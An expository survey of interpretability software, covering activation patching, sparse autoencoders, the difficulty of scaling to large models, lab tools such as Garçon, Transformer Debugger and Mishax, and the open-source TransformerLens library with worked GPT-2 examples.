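# Interpretability tools inside frontier AI labs and in open source

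## What interpretability research needs from its software

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers record the numbers that a language model computes between the prompt and the answer, change some of them to see what happens, and look for patterns that a person can name. A chat window doesn't give access to these numbers, so the field depends on special software. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, wrote such software for their own staff. Outsiders wrote public counterparts, including TransformerLens, pyvene, nnsight, SAELens and Neuronpedia. How far the public tools have caught up, and whether academic research suffers where they have not, depends on what the research requires of its tools.

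### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention runs as a set of parallel "heads" and moves information only from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP then works on each position separately and often retrieves facts.

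Both parts add their results to the vector already there, so the vector at a token position is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer l as a plain sum:

hₗ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for layers k = 1 to l

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. The model runs again for each further token.

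The sum makes the research tractable because every head and every MLP has its own term, which a researcher can measure or delete. But later layers take the running total as their input, so deleting a term from layer 5 also changes what layers 6 onward compute.

### Reading and changing activations

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the model computes while producing its output. Researchers usually access activations with a hook, which is their own code that runs at a named point inside the model and can read or replace the activation there. PyTorch, the programming library behind most open models, has hooks built in. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A hook in the MLP of layer 16 sets three neurons to 10 at the last token, which changes the model's answer from "truth"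 to "lie".

Most studies need many activations, so researchers store them in an activation cache and analyse them afterwards. They can use the cache to find out what information is present. With a technique called the logit lens, for instance, a researcher applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from a middle layer and reads off the tokens it comes closest to. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, gives "France" first and "Paris" third. To test whether the model uses that information for its answer, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation during a run.

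Activation patching is the intervention that most tools are built around. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting activations in one run with cached ones from a run on a different input; the same technique also goes by the names causal tracing and interchange intervention. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris", and the researcher caches the activations.
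2. The model completes a near-identical prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, while a hook replaces one activation with its counterpart from the first run.

In the demonstration, moving the "Tower" vector into the other run at layer 20 changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so that single vector carried enough information to produce the other answer. If the answer hadn't changed, the relevant information would have been somewhere else. In practice, a researcher repeats this at every layer and token position, so each pair of ten-token prompts requires 120 patched runs on a 12-layer model and 1,260 on a 126-layer model.

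Ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, can disagree with patching. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for chaining such operations together, repeats part of a well-known study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary". Patching in outputs from a corrupted prompt identified the same three attention heads as the original study, because patching these heads did the most damage to the right answer. Yet replacing all three heads' outputs with averages slightly raised the score for the right name over the wrong one, from 3.484 to 3.520, when it should have fallen if the heads were important. Other heads may have made up the loss. A researcher whose software offered only one of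 the two operations would have drawn a different conclusion about how much the three heads matter.

### Features and where they come from

Heads and neurons are built into the architecture, but they are often poor units of meaning. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the same vector. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Researchers nevertheless look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that each appear to stand for one concept.

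The main instrument for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. During training it minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt version and z the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises switching on many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to balance the two. (A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150.)

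The features in a trained dictionary come without labels. To interpret a feature, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely. A feature dashboard puts this evidence on one page, usually with a label written by a language model. A researcher can also start from a concept and look for features that match it. Makou and colleagues ran six sentences about California through a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the word "California", and then added the vector of a chosen feature at layer 20 while the model generated text.

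Barez and colleagues give four to eight times the width of the residual stream as the standard dictionary size for middle layers. At eight times, a set covering every layer of GPT-2 small would hold about 74,000 features, and one for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, about 16.5 million. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary can be features that almost never activate, and others duplicate or absorb one another. Someone who saw only a list of labels, without the underlying texts, would miss most of these faults.

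Interpretability software has to give researchers access to the inside of a running model, train feature dictionaries on stored activations, and let researchers browse the results. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining language models, follows the same order. It collects activations, fits a concept model to them, and then labels the concepts. Most of the public tools specialise. TransformerLens, pyvene and nnsight give access, SAELens handles sparse autoencoders (a type of feature dictionary), and Neuronpedia is a browser. Makou and colleagues say they wrote another framework because researchers who combine several libraries have to translate one library's names and data formats into the next one's. Attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on a single prompt, use all three kinds of tool.

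### The problem of size

Most of this is easy to program on a small model. The table compares GPT-2 small, still a common test subject, with Llama 3.1 405B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. The memory figures for a residual-stream cache equal layers × width × tokens × bytes per number.

| | GPT-2 small (32-bit) | Llama 3.1 405B (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 126 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 16,384 |
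| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 128 |
| Weights | 0.5 GB | 810 GB |
| Cache of one residual vector per layer and token | 38 MB | 4.2 GB |
| Cache of all attention patterns | 0.6 GB | 34 GB |

A laptop can hold everything in the first column. In the second column, the weights alone exceed the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta spread the model over 16 GPUs in two machines. Meta also ran it with many of its numbers cut to 8 bits, which saves memory but slightly alters the activations a researcher would want to measure.

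Splitting a model over several GPUs breaks simple hook code. Under the most common scheme, tensor parallelism, each GPU computes a share of a layer's heads and neurons, so a hook on one GPU captures only that share. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods as designed for a single device and incompatible with this arrangement.

The figures in the table are also for one prompt. A thousand prompts of the same length would fill 4.2 TB with residual vectors from the larger model, and training a feature dictionary takes far more text than that. Storage is a problem even for modest studies. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracked the residual stream of several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) as they wrote out their reasoning. This produced about 3 TB of files over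 several weeks to months of running time. The main burden was saving the activations rather than generating the text.

### Why ordinary inference software falls short

Companies and universities already run large models every day on inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang. These engines are built to produce text quickly and cheaply, and much of their speed comes from not keeping the intermediate values a researcher would want to see. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles. Engines replay prerecorded sequences of GPU operations, so a researcher's code can't run partway through. They reserve nearly all the GPU's memory for serving requests. They also fuse the steps of attention into one operation, so the table of attention scores never exists in memory. Engines also process many users' requests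 together in batches, so anyone who captures an activation has to work out which request and token it belongs to, as *Undercurrent* (2026) describes.

Researchers commonly load open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return the residual stream after each layer and the attention patterns, but little else. PyTorch hooks also give access to the inputs and outputs of each module in the model. To access a value that a module computes and uses internally, someone has to rewrite the module.

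Inference engines have begun to give access to models' internal states. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes a feature, added in vLLM 0.18.0, that saves the residual stream at chosen layers. It was built for training small draft models that speed up generation, so it covers the prompt but not the generated text, and it cannot change activations. It writes to disk because the data is too large to send back with a reply. For example, 8,000 tokens at four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 268 MB. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in that both reads and alters activations. The paper's claim that vLLM itself gives no access to internal states holds for changing them, but the newer feature can read some of them.

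Capturing a model's activations need not slow it much, either. Yu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.4 to 6.8 percent for their own capture system when it processed text in bulk. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, extracted activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 8.1 times faster than Transformers did, at about 20 percent below vLLM's normal speed. It also tested three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, in under five minutes on four servers. The developers ran the speed comparison on the cluster for which they had tuned their tool, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. They say the tool handles only the residual stream and recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for work on other parts of the model, so researchers still have to choose between speed and freedom to experiment.

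### Software, computing power and access

All of this requires having the model itself, and outsiders do not have the leading commercial ones. They send text to an API, a programming interface on the company's servers, and get text back. OpenAI's API reference lists tool results, an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, and the log probabilities of the output tokens as extra data a customer can request, but not activations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no developer of a closed model is known to provide internal states.

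The reasons are partly commercial and partly about security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse engineer a model, possibly down to its weights, but adds that a company could reduce the risk by serving them through an API and keeping the parameters on its own machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their system on the same terms, but acknowledge that it gives no access to a closed model unless the company chooses to do so.

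Outsiders can therefore lack the software, the computing power or access to the model. A student with a laptop and a free library has all three for GPT-2 small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same student has the software and can download the weights, but has nowhere to run them. For Claude or GPT-6, the student lacks access to the model, which no library or number of GPUs can provide. Each gap has a different remedy (writing code, paying for hardware or persuading a company), though complaints about "tooling" often don't distinguish between them. A lab's own researchers already have the model and the hardware, so the software is the part they have to make themselves.

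## Garçon and other experiment software built inside the labs

In December 2021, Anthropic described Garçon, the software its researchers used to experiment on the company's language models (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The write-up is still the most detailed public account of a frontier lab's experiment software.

Anthropic built Garçon because there was no obvious way to use PyTorch hooks on a model spread over several machines from a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results). Garçon keeps the model running on a server, and researchers send experiments to it from the notebook.

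### Running an experiment

A researcher starts a Garçon server with one command that specifies a server name and the storage path of a saved model. Garçon determines the configuration and number of GPUs automatically. The researcher then connects from a notebook or script and gets an object that represents the remote model. The researcher can also launch a server from inside the notebook. Garçon then names the server after the model's path, so rerunning the cell reconnects to it instead of loading a second copy. A server launched this way shuts down after an hour without use.

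The simplest request is a forward pass, one run of the model over a text, which returns the scores for the next token at every position. To see inside the model, the researcher attaches a probe function, Garçon's version of a hook, to a probe point. Probe points are named places in the model, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, where Garçon can read or replace a tensor (an array of numbers). The function receives the tensor and a "save context", a container for whatever the researcher wants to keep. The model continues with the original tensor unless the function returns a new one.

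In simplified form, an experiment that switches off one neuron and looks for the effect in the next layer goes like this:

```
def ablate(save, x):
    x[all tokens, neuron 123] = 0
    return x                 # the model continues with this tensor

def read(save, x):
    save.copy = x            # returns nothing, so nothing changes

model = connect("shared-server")
model.forward(text, probes = {"layer 4 neurons": ablate,
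                              "layer 5 neurons": read})
after = model.recordings()["layer 5 neurons"].copy
```

The researcher would compare `after` with a reading from a run without the ablation. Probes also work on backward passes, which compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in an activation would change a quantity the researcher chooses. The same object gives access to the model's parameters, which are named by the same scheme as the probe points. Researchers could download the parameters from storage instead, but then they would have to learn a second interface.

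### What happens on the server

Garçon was only about 1,000 lines of code, because it relied heavily on systems Anthropic already had for running models across many machines. The server runs one process per GPU. One of them, "rank 0", listens for requests and broadcasts each one to the others, and all the processes execute it at the same time. If the result is on other GPUs, the server gathers it to rank 0, which sends it to the notebook. A researcher can therefore ask for layer 4 without knowing which machine holds it.

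Garçon sends probe functions to the server with cloudpickle, a Python library that converts objects, including newly written functions, into bytes and back. Researchers can therefore write a new measurement in the notebook without changing or restarting the server. However, the server runs whatever Python it receives, which is acceptable among colleagues, but a service open to strangers would need tighter limits. Garçon sends large tensors by a more direct route, because experiments often handle tens of gigabytes and pickling that much data would waste time.

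Each connection has its own save context, so several people can share one loaded copy of a model (co-tenancy). But all the processes carry out each request together, so one person's long job would presumably hold up everyone else's.

### Why the researcher's code runs next to the model

Elhage and colleagues admit that the interface is clumsy. A researcher has to write a probe, run the model and then fetch the result in a separate step. Saving every activation for people to look through afterwards would be simpler, but it would produce an enormous amount of data on a large model, so Garçon saves only what a probe specifies. A probe can also shrink the data before it leaves the server, for instance by keeping a single token position or one summary number. Because the save context persists between runs, a probe can build up a result over many texts.

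Finding the tokens in the training data that activate each neuron most strongly can mean running millions of texts through the model. In Garçon, a probe at each MLP layer keeps a list of every neuron's ten highest activations. After each text, the probe updates the lists with any higher values and discards the other activations, so the researcher fetches only the finished lists.

The table roughly estimates the saving for the two models compared earlier, over a million texts of 1,024 tokens each. The estimate is based on 12 bytes per list entry, enough for the activation, the text's number and the token's position.

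| | GPT-2 small (32-bit) | Llama 3.1 405B (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 6.7 million |
| All their activations | 151 TB | 13.7 PB |
| Top-ten lists | 4 MB | 0.8 GB |

Elhage and colleagues say that returning the full activations for each text would make this kind of job orders of magnitude slower. For smaller jobs they wrote a wrapper, `easy_garcon`, which is less powerful but makes it simpler to analyse one text at a time. They thought of the probes as an "assembly language" and planned to build more convenient tools on top of them as they learned what researchers needed.

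### Time to first plot

Garçon was also useful for models small enough to run in a notebook. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU takes a while, and Anthropic could leave servers running with the most popular models already loaded. This shortened the wait before a new experiment produces its first result. Elhage and colleagues call this wait the "time to first plot", a phrase they borrowed from users of the programming language Julia. People in deep learning often ignore it because training a large model takes so long anyway, but an interpretability researcher may try many small ideas in a day and, without a running server, could face the delay each time. At 2 GB per second, for example, loading the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take almost seven minutes.

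By the end of 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team was using Garçon for nearly all its work, and other teams at the company occasionally used it to explore models. This account comes from the people who built the tool, and they give no usage figures.

Anthropic published a description of Garçon but didn't release the code. Elhage and colleagues explain that the implementation was "very tied to the particular details of our model code and our infrastructure", and they invited other labs to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar. The explanation is believable, since a thousand lines of code that depend on a private system would not run anywhere else. This doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote no version for public models, but it had little need of one because it had its own models to study.

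### OpenAI's Transformer Debugger

OpenAI released *Transformer Debugger* (2024), which its Superalignment team built to help people find circuits in small models. Circuits are groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Unlike Garçon, whose users write code, Transformer Debugger is meant for exploring a model before writing any.

A user might ask why the model chose one token over another, or why an attention head attends to a certain word. The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features that contributed, traces the connections between them, and shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each one. The user can then intervene and watch the behaviour change. OpenAI demonstrated this on GPT-2 small, with the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as in the patching study. InfoQ (2024) reprinted a comment in which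 Jan Leike of OpenAI called the tool "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually".

The software's two main parts are the Neuron Viewer, a web page where the user works, and an activation server, which either runs the model or fetches stored results from the cloud. According to the documentation, *Activation Server*, the server can also load sparse autoencoders, and the page then gains buttons for switching from neurons or attention heads to features. Users who want an operation the page doesn't offer have to change the source code, while a Garçon user could send a new function.

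The server can also generate explanations and score them. For scoring, a language model reads the explanation and estimates how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. The closer the estimates are to the real activations, the better the explanation. OpenAI's earlier method used the probabilities that its API returned for the prompt's tokens, so a single pass covered the whole text. The relevant production models no longer provide those probabilities, so by default the released code asks the model to write out its estimates as text, which is much slower and less reliable. For many requests, the server logs an error and returns an estimate of zero for every token. Outsiders had all of the code, but this part still depended on OpenAI's commercial API.

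Transformer Debugger gives little indication of how OpenAI's staff studied their largest models. OpenAI presented it as a tool for small models, and nothing in the release covers models split across machines.

### Google DeepMind's tools for JAX

Google DeepMind works mainly in JAX, a programming library that gets much of its speed from compilation. JAX first runs the model's code with placeholders instead of real numbers, then turns the result into a fixed program for the hardware. Researchers who want to pause the model partway through a run and change something have to fit that into the compiled program, and they may also be working on model code that belongs to another team. In the April 2024 post *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, János Kramár described how the interpretability team dealt with both problems.

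Researchers need to tag each value in the model's code that they might want to read or change. The owners of the code may not want tags all over it, and a private tagged copy soon goes out of date. Kramár's solution was a list of find-and-replace instructions that the program applies to the code when it runs. One instruction finds the line that adds the MLP's output to the residual stream and replaces it with a line that does the same thing but also tags the output. The program matches code by its grammatical structure, so the instructions still work if the owners change spacing or comments, though presumably not if they rewrite the line itself.

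The team also wanted a better way to use the tagged values than an existing tool, Harvest, which could only read them or overwrite them with values prepared in advance. If a new value depended on the one the model computed, the researcher had to run the model once to collect the old value and again to insert the new one. Putting a sparse autoencoder into every layer, with each layer receiving the altered output of the one before, took a separate run for every layer.

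Hook functions like Garçon's do all this in one run, and Kramár thought them fully flexible but clunkier than necessary. The team preferred an ordinary loop:

```
for layer, name, value in model_run(text):
    if name == "MLP output":
        replace value with autoencoder(value)
```

The Python library greenlet made this possible. The model's run pauses at each tag, passes the value to the loop, and resumes with whatever the loop returns. JAX can still compile the model and the loop together because they run in the same thread. But the loop receives placeholders during compilation, so a researcher who tries to store them outside the compiled function gets an error.

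Compilation also adds to the time to first plot. In exploratory work, changing the prompt length or the activations requested can require recompiling. JAX can save time by compiling one layer and looping over it, since a model's layers are mostly identical. But with the standard way of extracting activations, looping fills memory with values from every layer even when the researcher wants only one. Kramár avoided this by rearranging how the loop carries the values along. In preliminary tests on medium-sized models such as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, his version compiled several times faster and ran at about the same speed.

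By the end of July 2024, the Google DeepMind team had released the find-and-replace tool and the loop as a public library called *Mishax*. It comes with an example for Google's Gemma models and a warning that careless patching can make a codebase harder to maintain. Anthropic had said that Garçon was too closely tied to its model code to be worth sharing. Mishax patches whatever code the user supplies, so Google could publish it without revealing anything about Gemini, its commercial model.

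Few outsiders seem to have adopted Google DeepMind's library. When an index recorded its repository, it had 134 stars (bookmarks from other users) and eight copies, and it had not changed for about a year. Stars are a poor measure of use, but the library is aimed at JAX users and most open models run on PyTorch, so its potential audience was small.

*Penzai + Treescope* describes Penzai, another JAX library from Google DeepMind, which represents a model as a plain data structure with the steps of the computation as visible parts. A researcher can insert a new step between two existing ones to save or alter a value there. Its companion, Treescope, displays models and large arrays of numbers in a notebook. Penzai needs a version of the model written in Penzai, such as the one it includes for Gemma 7B, whereas Mishax works on the model's original code.

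### What the labs use now

Most of the recent evidence comes from job advertisements, which describe what a company wants to build and may exaggerate the need for it. They do show that Garçon still existed years after it was described in 2021. Anthropic's 2024 advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists it among typical projects, as does a later version that was online in April 2026. How much of the original design remains is not public.

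The 2026 version also describes work that goes well beyond the 2021 server. The interpretability team runs its own modified inference software so researchers can edit activations while the model is producing text. Other projects include collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations, and applying interventions at scale for safety research. The team's methods now feed into safety audits of frontier models, which have deadlines. Anthropic says that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck" for its research, even though the job pays $315,000 to $560,000 a year.

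By about August 2026, Anthropic was hiring for a new infrastructure group within its interpretability team. One project listed in the job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, is a "hardened research environment" in which staff can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models. Anthropic wants to give its researchers deep access while keeping the models and data secure. Other tasks include managing petabytes of research data and turning research code into dependable audit software. The advertisement does not mention Garçon, and Anthropic has not said whether the new environment will replace it.

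Much of the work at Google DeepMind has also moved into the software that serves real users. In early 2025 its interpretability team reported that one of its researchers had solved "a bunch of gnarly infrastructure issues" to get at Gemini's activations inside highly optimised inference code. The team wanted to use those activations to stop violations of safety policies, and later projects could reuse the software. The team did not name the software or say whether it uses anything from Mishax. When recruiting at the time, the team warned applicants that working with frontier systems could be messy and might involve tedious engineering. It also said that some results would involve details of Gemini that it couldn't publish, but that researchers could often repeat the work on an open model and publish that instead.

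Outsiders can do similar engineering when they have the weights. The interpretability company Goodfire modified an inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company applied its techniques to the model in one overnight run. Like Kramár, Goodfire's engineers tried to change as little of the original code as possible.

OpenAI has disclosed the least about its current tools. Its 2026 job listing *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability* asks for someone to "engineer infrastructure for studying model internals at scale" but doesn't name any of that infrastructure. In *Software Engineer, Infrastructure*, the company describes an internal system called Neptune. Hundreds of its researchers rely on Neptune and related systems to compare training runs and find faults in them. Neptune stores and plots measurements taken during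 training. OpenAI does not present it as a way to read or change activations, and has not publicly described the software its researchers use to do that on its current models.

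## TransformerLens: a former lab researcher's public substitute

Neel Nanda was at Anthropic when he, Elhage and colleagues described Garçon in 2021. He later left to do independent research and could no longer use it. There was plenty of good public software for training and running language models, but very little for studying their internals. Nanda wrote his own library because, he says in the TransformerLens README, he was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He released it in 2022, originally as EasyTransformer, and says Garçon's interface inspired its core features. By the time the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was also producing material to help others enter the field.

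Like Garçon's builders, Nanda wanted to minimize the wait between having an idea and seeing the result, as he explains in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. But he wrote the library for people with little hardware, who he thought could work on many open problems with a small model in an online notebook. TransformerLens loads the model directly into the researcher's Python session, without a server.

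### One form for every model

Open models use different names and layouts for the same parts in their code. For instance, an attention head computes a query and a key for each token, which determine where the head attends, and a value, which holds the information it copies. GPT-2 computes all three with one large matrix, while many other models use separate matrices.

TransformerLens originally handled such differences by copying the published weights of each supported model into its own transformer implementation, `HookedTransformer`, which had separate query, key and value matrices for every head. Code written for one model then worked on the others.

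Every intermediate value in this transformer has a hook point, the counterpart of Garçon's probe points. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* lists 17 hook points in each layer and four outside the layers, for a total of 208 in GPT-2 small. Some give access to values that PyTorch's built-in hooks often can't reach, such as the attention scores before and after the model turns them into percentages.

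Researchers mostly use two functions. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and returns all these activations along with the output. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, they take up about 11 MB, so a researcher can keep everything and decide later what to look at. At 1,024 tokens they take up about 1.9 GB, most of it attention tables. Keeping every activation would be unworkable on a frontier model.

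The second, `run_with_hooks`, attaches the researcher's functions to chosen hook points for a single run. These functions work like Garçon's probe functions. In one demonstration, zeroing the value vectors of one head in GPT-2 small's first layer raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 3.999 to 4.117 on a sentence about language processing. If a function crashes mid-run, the hooks can stay attached and affect later experiments until the researcher resets them.

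Nanda used a function that only takes measurements to look for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current one last time. He gave GPT-2 small 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how much each head attended to the token 49 places back. Head 5 in layer 5 scored extremely high (the library counts layers and heads from zero). He repeated the search on DistilGPT-2, a version with half as many layers, by changing the model's name in the code.

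### Simplifying the weights

`HookedTransformer` also rewrites the weights as it loads them. Most of the rewriting deals with LayerNorm, the rescaling step that GPT-2 applies each time an attention layer or MLP reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm takes a vector x, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation to get x′. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight w and adds a learned bias b. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix M and adds its own bias c:

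(w ⊙ x′ + b)M + c = x′(diag(w)M) + (bM + c)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and diag(w) is a matrix with w along its diagonal. The right-hand side gives the same answer with one matrix and one bias. In a step called folding LayerNorm, the library therefore computes the two bracketed terms once and stores them as the layer's new weights.

Folding makes the weights easier to compare. Suppose a neuron reads two entries of the residual stream with weights 0.5 and 0.2, after LayerNorm has multiplied the entries by 0.1 and 2. Folding includes those multipliers in the weights, which become 0.05 and 0.4, so the second entry now appears more important than the first.

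The derivation in the TransformerLens code justifies three further changes:

- LayerNorm always subtracts the mean, so the mean of a residual-stream vector never affects anything. The library removes it from everything that layers write to the stream.
- Adding the same amount to every token's final score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the library centres these scores, known as logits, on zero.
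- A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so any bias in its value vectors contributes the same constant to every output. The library moves these constants into one bias for the whole attention layer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can't be folded away, because the standard deviation depends on the input. Researchers often treat it as fixed at its value during the run.

The processed model gives every token the same probability as the original, apart from rounding, but some of its internal values differ. Patching a whole head from one run into another gives the same result with or without the processing. Zeroing a head might not, because the processing moves the head's constant into the layer, where it remains after the head is zeroed. Two people who zero the same head can therefore get different results if only one of them used the default settings.

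Folding can also reveal effects that were hard to see. GPT-2's last LayerNorm has a bias that, once folded, becomes a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. The bonus is 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary", which makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary", all else being equal. Anyone testing whether the model can choose between these names has to allow for that difference.

### Patching one attention head

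The sentences about Mary and John come from a task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs this task and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the demo, Nanda looks for the same circuit with quicker, less rigorous methods.

The demo uses eight prompts in four pairs. In the first pair, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag should continue with "John". To measure success, Nanda takes the logit difference:

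LD = logit(correct name) − logit(other name)

Comparing only the two names excludes other questions, such as whether the next word should be a name at all. Each sentence also appears with the names swapped, so the model's general preference for "John" cancels out. The average LD is 3.55, which means the model typically gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other.

For the corrupted run, Nanda swaps the two prompts in each pair but keeps the original answers. The average LD is then −3.55, since these are the same eight prompts with right and wrong reversed. The patching score places each result between the two runs:

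score = (LD after patching − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the right answer. A patch that made the two names equally likely (an LD of 0) would score 0.5.

The code below, slightly simplified, patches `z` for head 6 in layer 8. Here, `z` is the average of the head's value vectors, weighted by how much the head attends to each token. In GPT-2 small, each head's `z` has 64 numbers at each token.

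```
clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompts)

def patch_head(z, hook):          # axes: prompt, token, head, 64 numbers
    z[:, :, 6, :] = cache[hook.name][:, :, 6, :]
    return z

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompts,
    fwd_hooks = [("blocks.8.attn.hook_z", patch_head)])
```

The model runs on the prompt in which Mary gave the bag, but this one head outputs what it computed on the prompt in which John gave it. Everything after layer 8 runs as usual on the altered residual stream. Repeating this for every head takes 144 runs.

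Head 6 in layer 8 was one of about ten that clearly mattered. To find out why, Nanda patched its value vectors and its attention pattern separately. Only patching the values made a difference, so the head attends to much the same place in both runs but copies different information from there. It attends from the last word back to the second mention of the repeated name. Heads in earlier layers detect that a name has occurred twice, this head moves that information to the end of the sentence, and heads in later layers use it to avoid the repeated name and copy the other one.

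Direct logit attribution, a simpler method, would have missed head 6 in layer 8. It calculates how much each head's contribution to the residual stream at the last token raises or lowers the logit difference. It picks out two heads in layer 9 that push strongly towards the right name, and one each in layers 10 and 11 that push against it. Head 6 in layer 8 affects the answer through these later heads, so it shows up only when a researcher changes it and lets the rest of the model respond.

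Patching results need interpretation too. The first MLP also got a high score, but Nanda thinks this is misleading, because GPT-2 small seems to use that layer to process every token whatever the task. The demo also missed the backup name movers, a class of heads Wang and colleagues had found that take over when the main heads fail. These backups may be why Makou and colleagues could remove three important heads without lowering the score. The demo recovered the outline of the circuit with eight prompts and an afternoon's work, but Wang and colleagues needed much more careful tests to work out the details, and even those left gaps.

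### What people used it for

Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, two of the researchers behind the original circuit study, wrote its code with EasyTransformer. The TransformerLens README lists eight later studies. *Progress Measures for Grokking* worked out the method a small network had learned for a type of addition, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* automated the search for circuits, which Nanda's demo does by hand. All eight date from 2023, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them, so the list is weak evidence of how widely the library spread.

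Other evidence suggests that TransformerLens spread widely. Sawant and Krejčí's review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), calls it a key practical tool for circuit experiments. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a competing library for a different kind of model, describes TransformerLens as the "de-facto substrate" of this research on models that generate text. In 2025 a commenter on Manifund, a charitable funding website, counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. depscope's *transformer-lens* page recorded 19,350 downloads a week in May 2026. Automated systems account for many downloads of any Python package, so the number of users is probably much smaller.

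Newcomers also began using the library to learn interpretability. Callum McDougall wrote the interpretability tutorials for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, around TransformerLens. Students build GPT-2 from scratch, look for induction heads and then reproduce the Mary and John study, with exercises and solutions at each stage. McDougall said on Manifund that the library had been "invaluable" in creating the course. Nanda also trained 12 tiny language models, with one to four layers each, for beginners to practise on. He saved about 200 snapshots of each model during training so people could study how its abilities developed.

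### The cost of rewriting every model

The common form made TransformerLens convenient to use but laborious to maintain. For each new architecture, someone had to work out how it differed from `HookedTransformer` and write code to cover the differences. Dumas (2025) gives this as a reason for building *nnterp* on the original model code instead.

Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as the main maintainer in April 2024. Many contributions had been waiting a long time for a reply, and the project merged around 30 of them in the first month. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were among users' most common complaints. People who wanted to add one often didn't know how, and those who tried had trouble matching the logits of the Hugging Face version.

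Even a correct reimplementation can give slightly different numbers, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. This usually makes little difference, but in Mixtral, an open-weight model that sends each token to a few of its "expert" sub-networks, a tiny error can change which experts the model picks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page gives a typical logit error of about 0.002 for Mixtral at 16-bit precision. That is small next to an LD of 3.55, but it could matter in an experiment looking for subtle effects. Users can reduce the error by turning off the weight processing or using higher precision.

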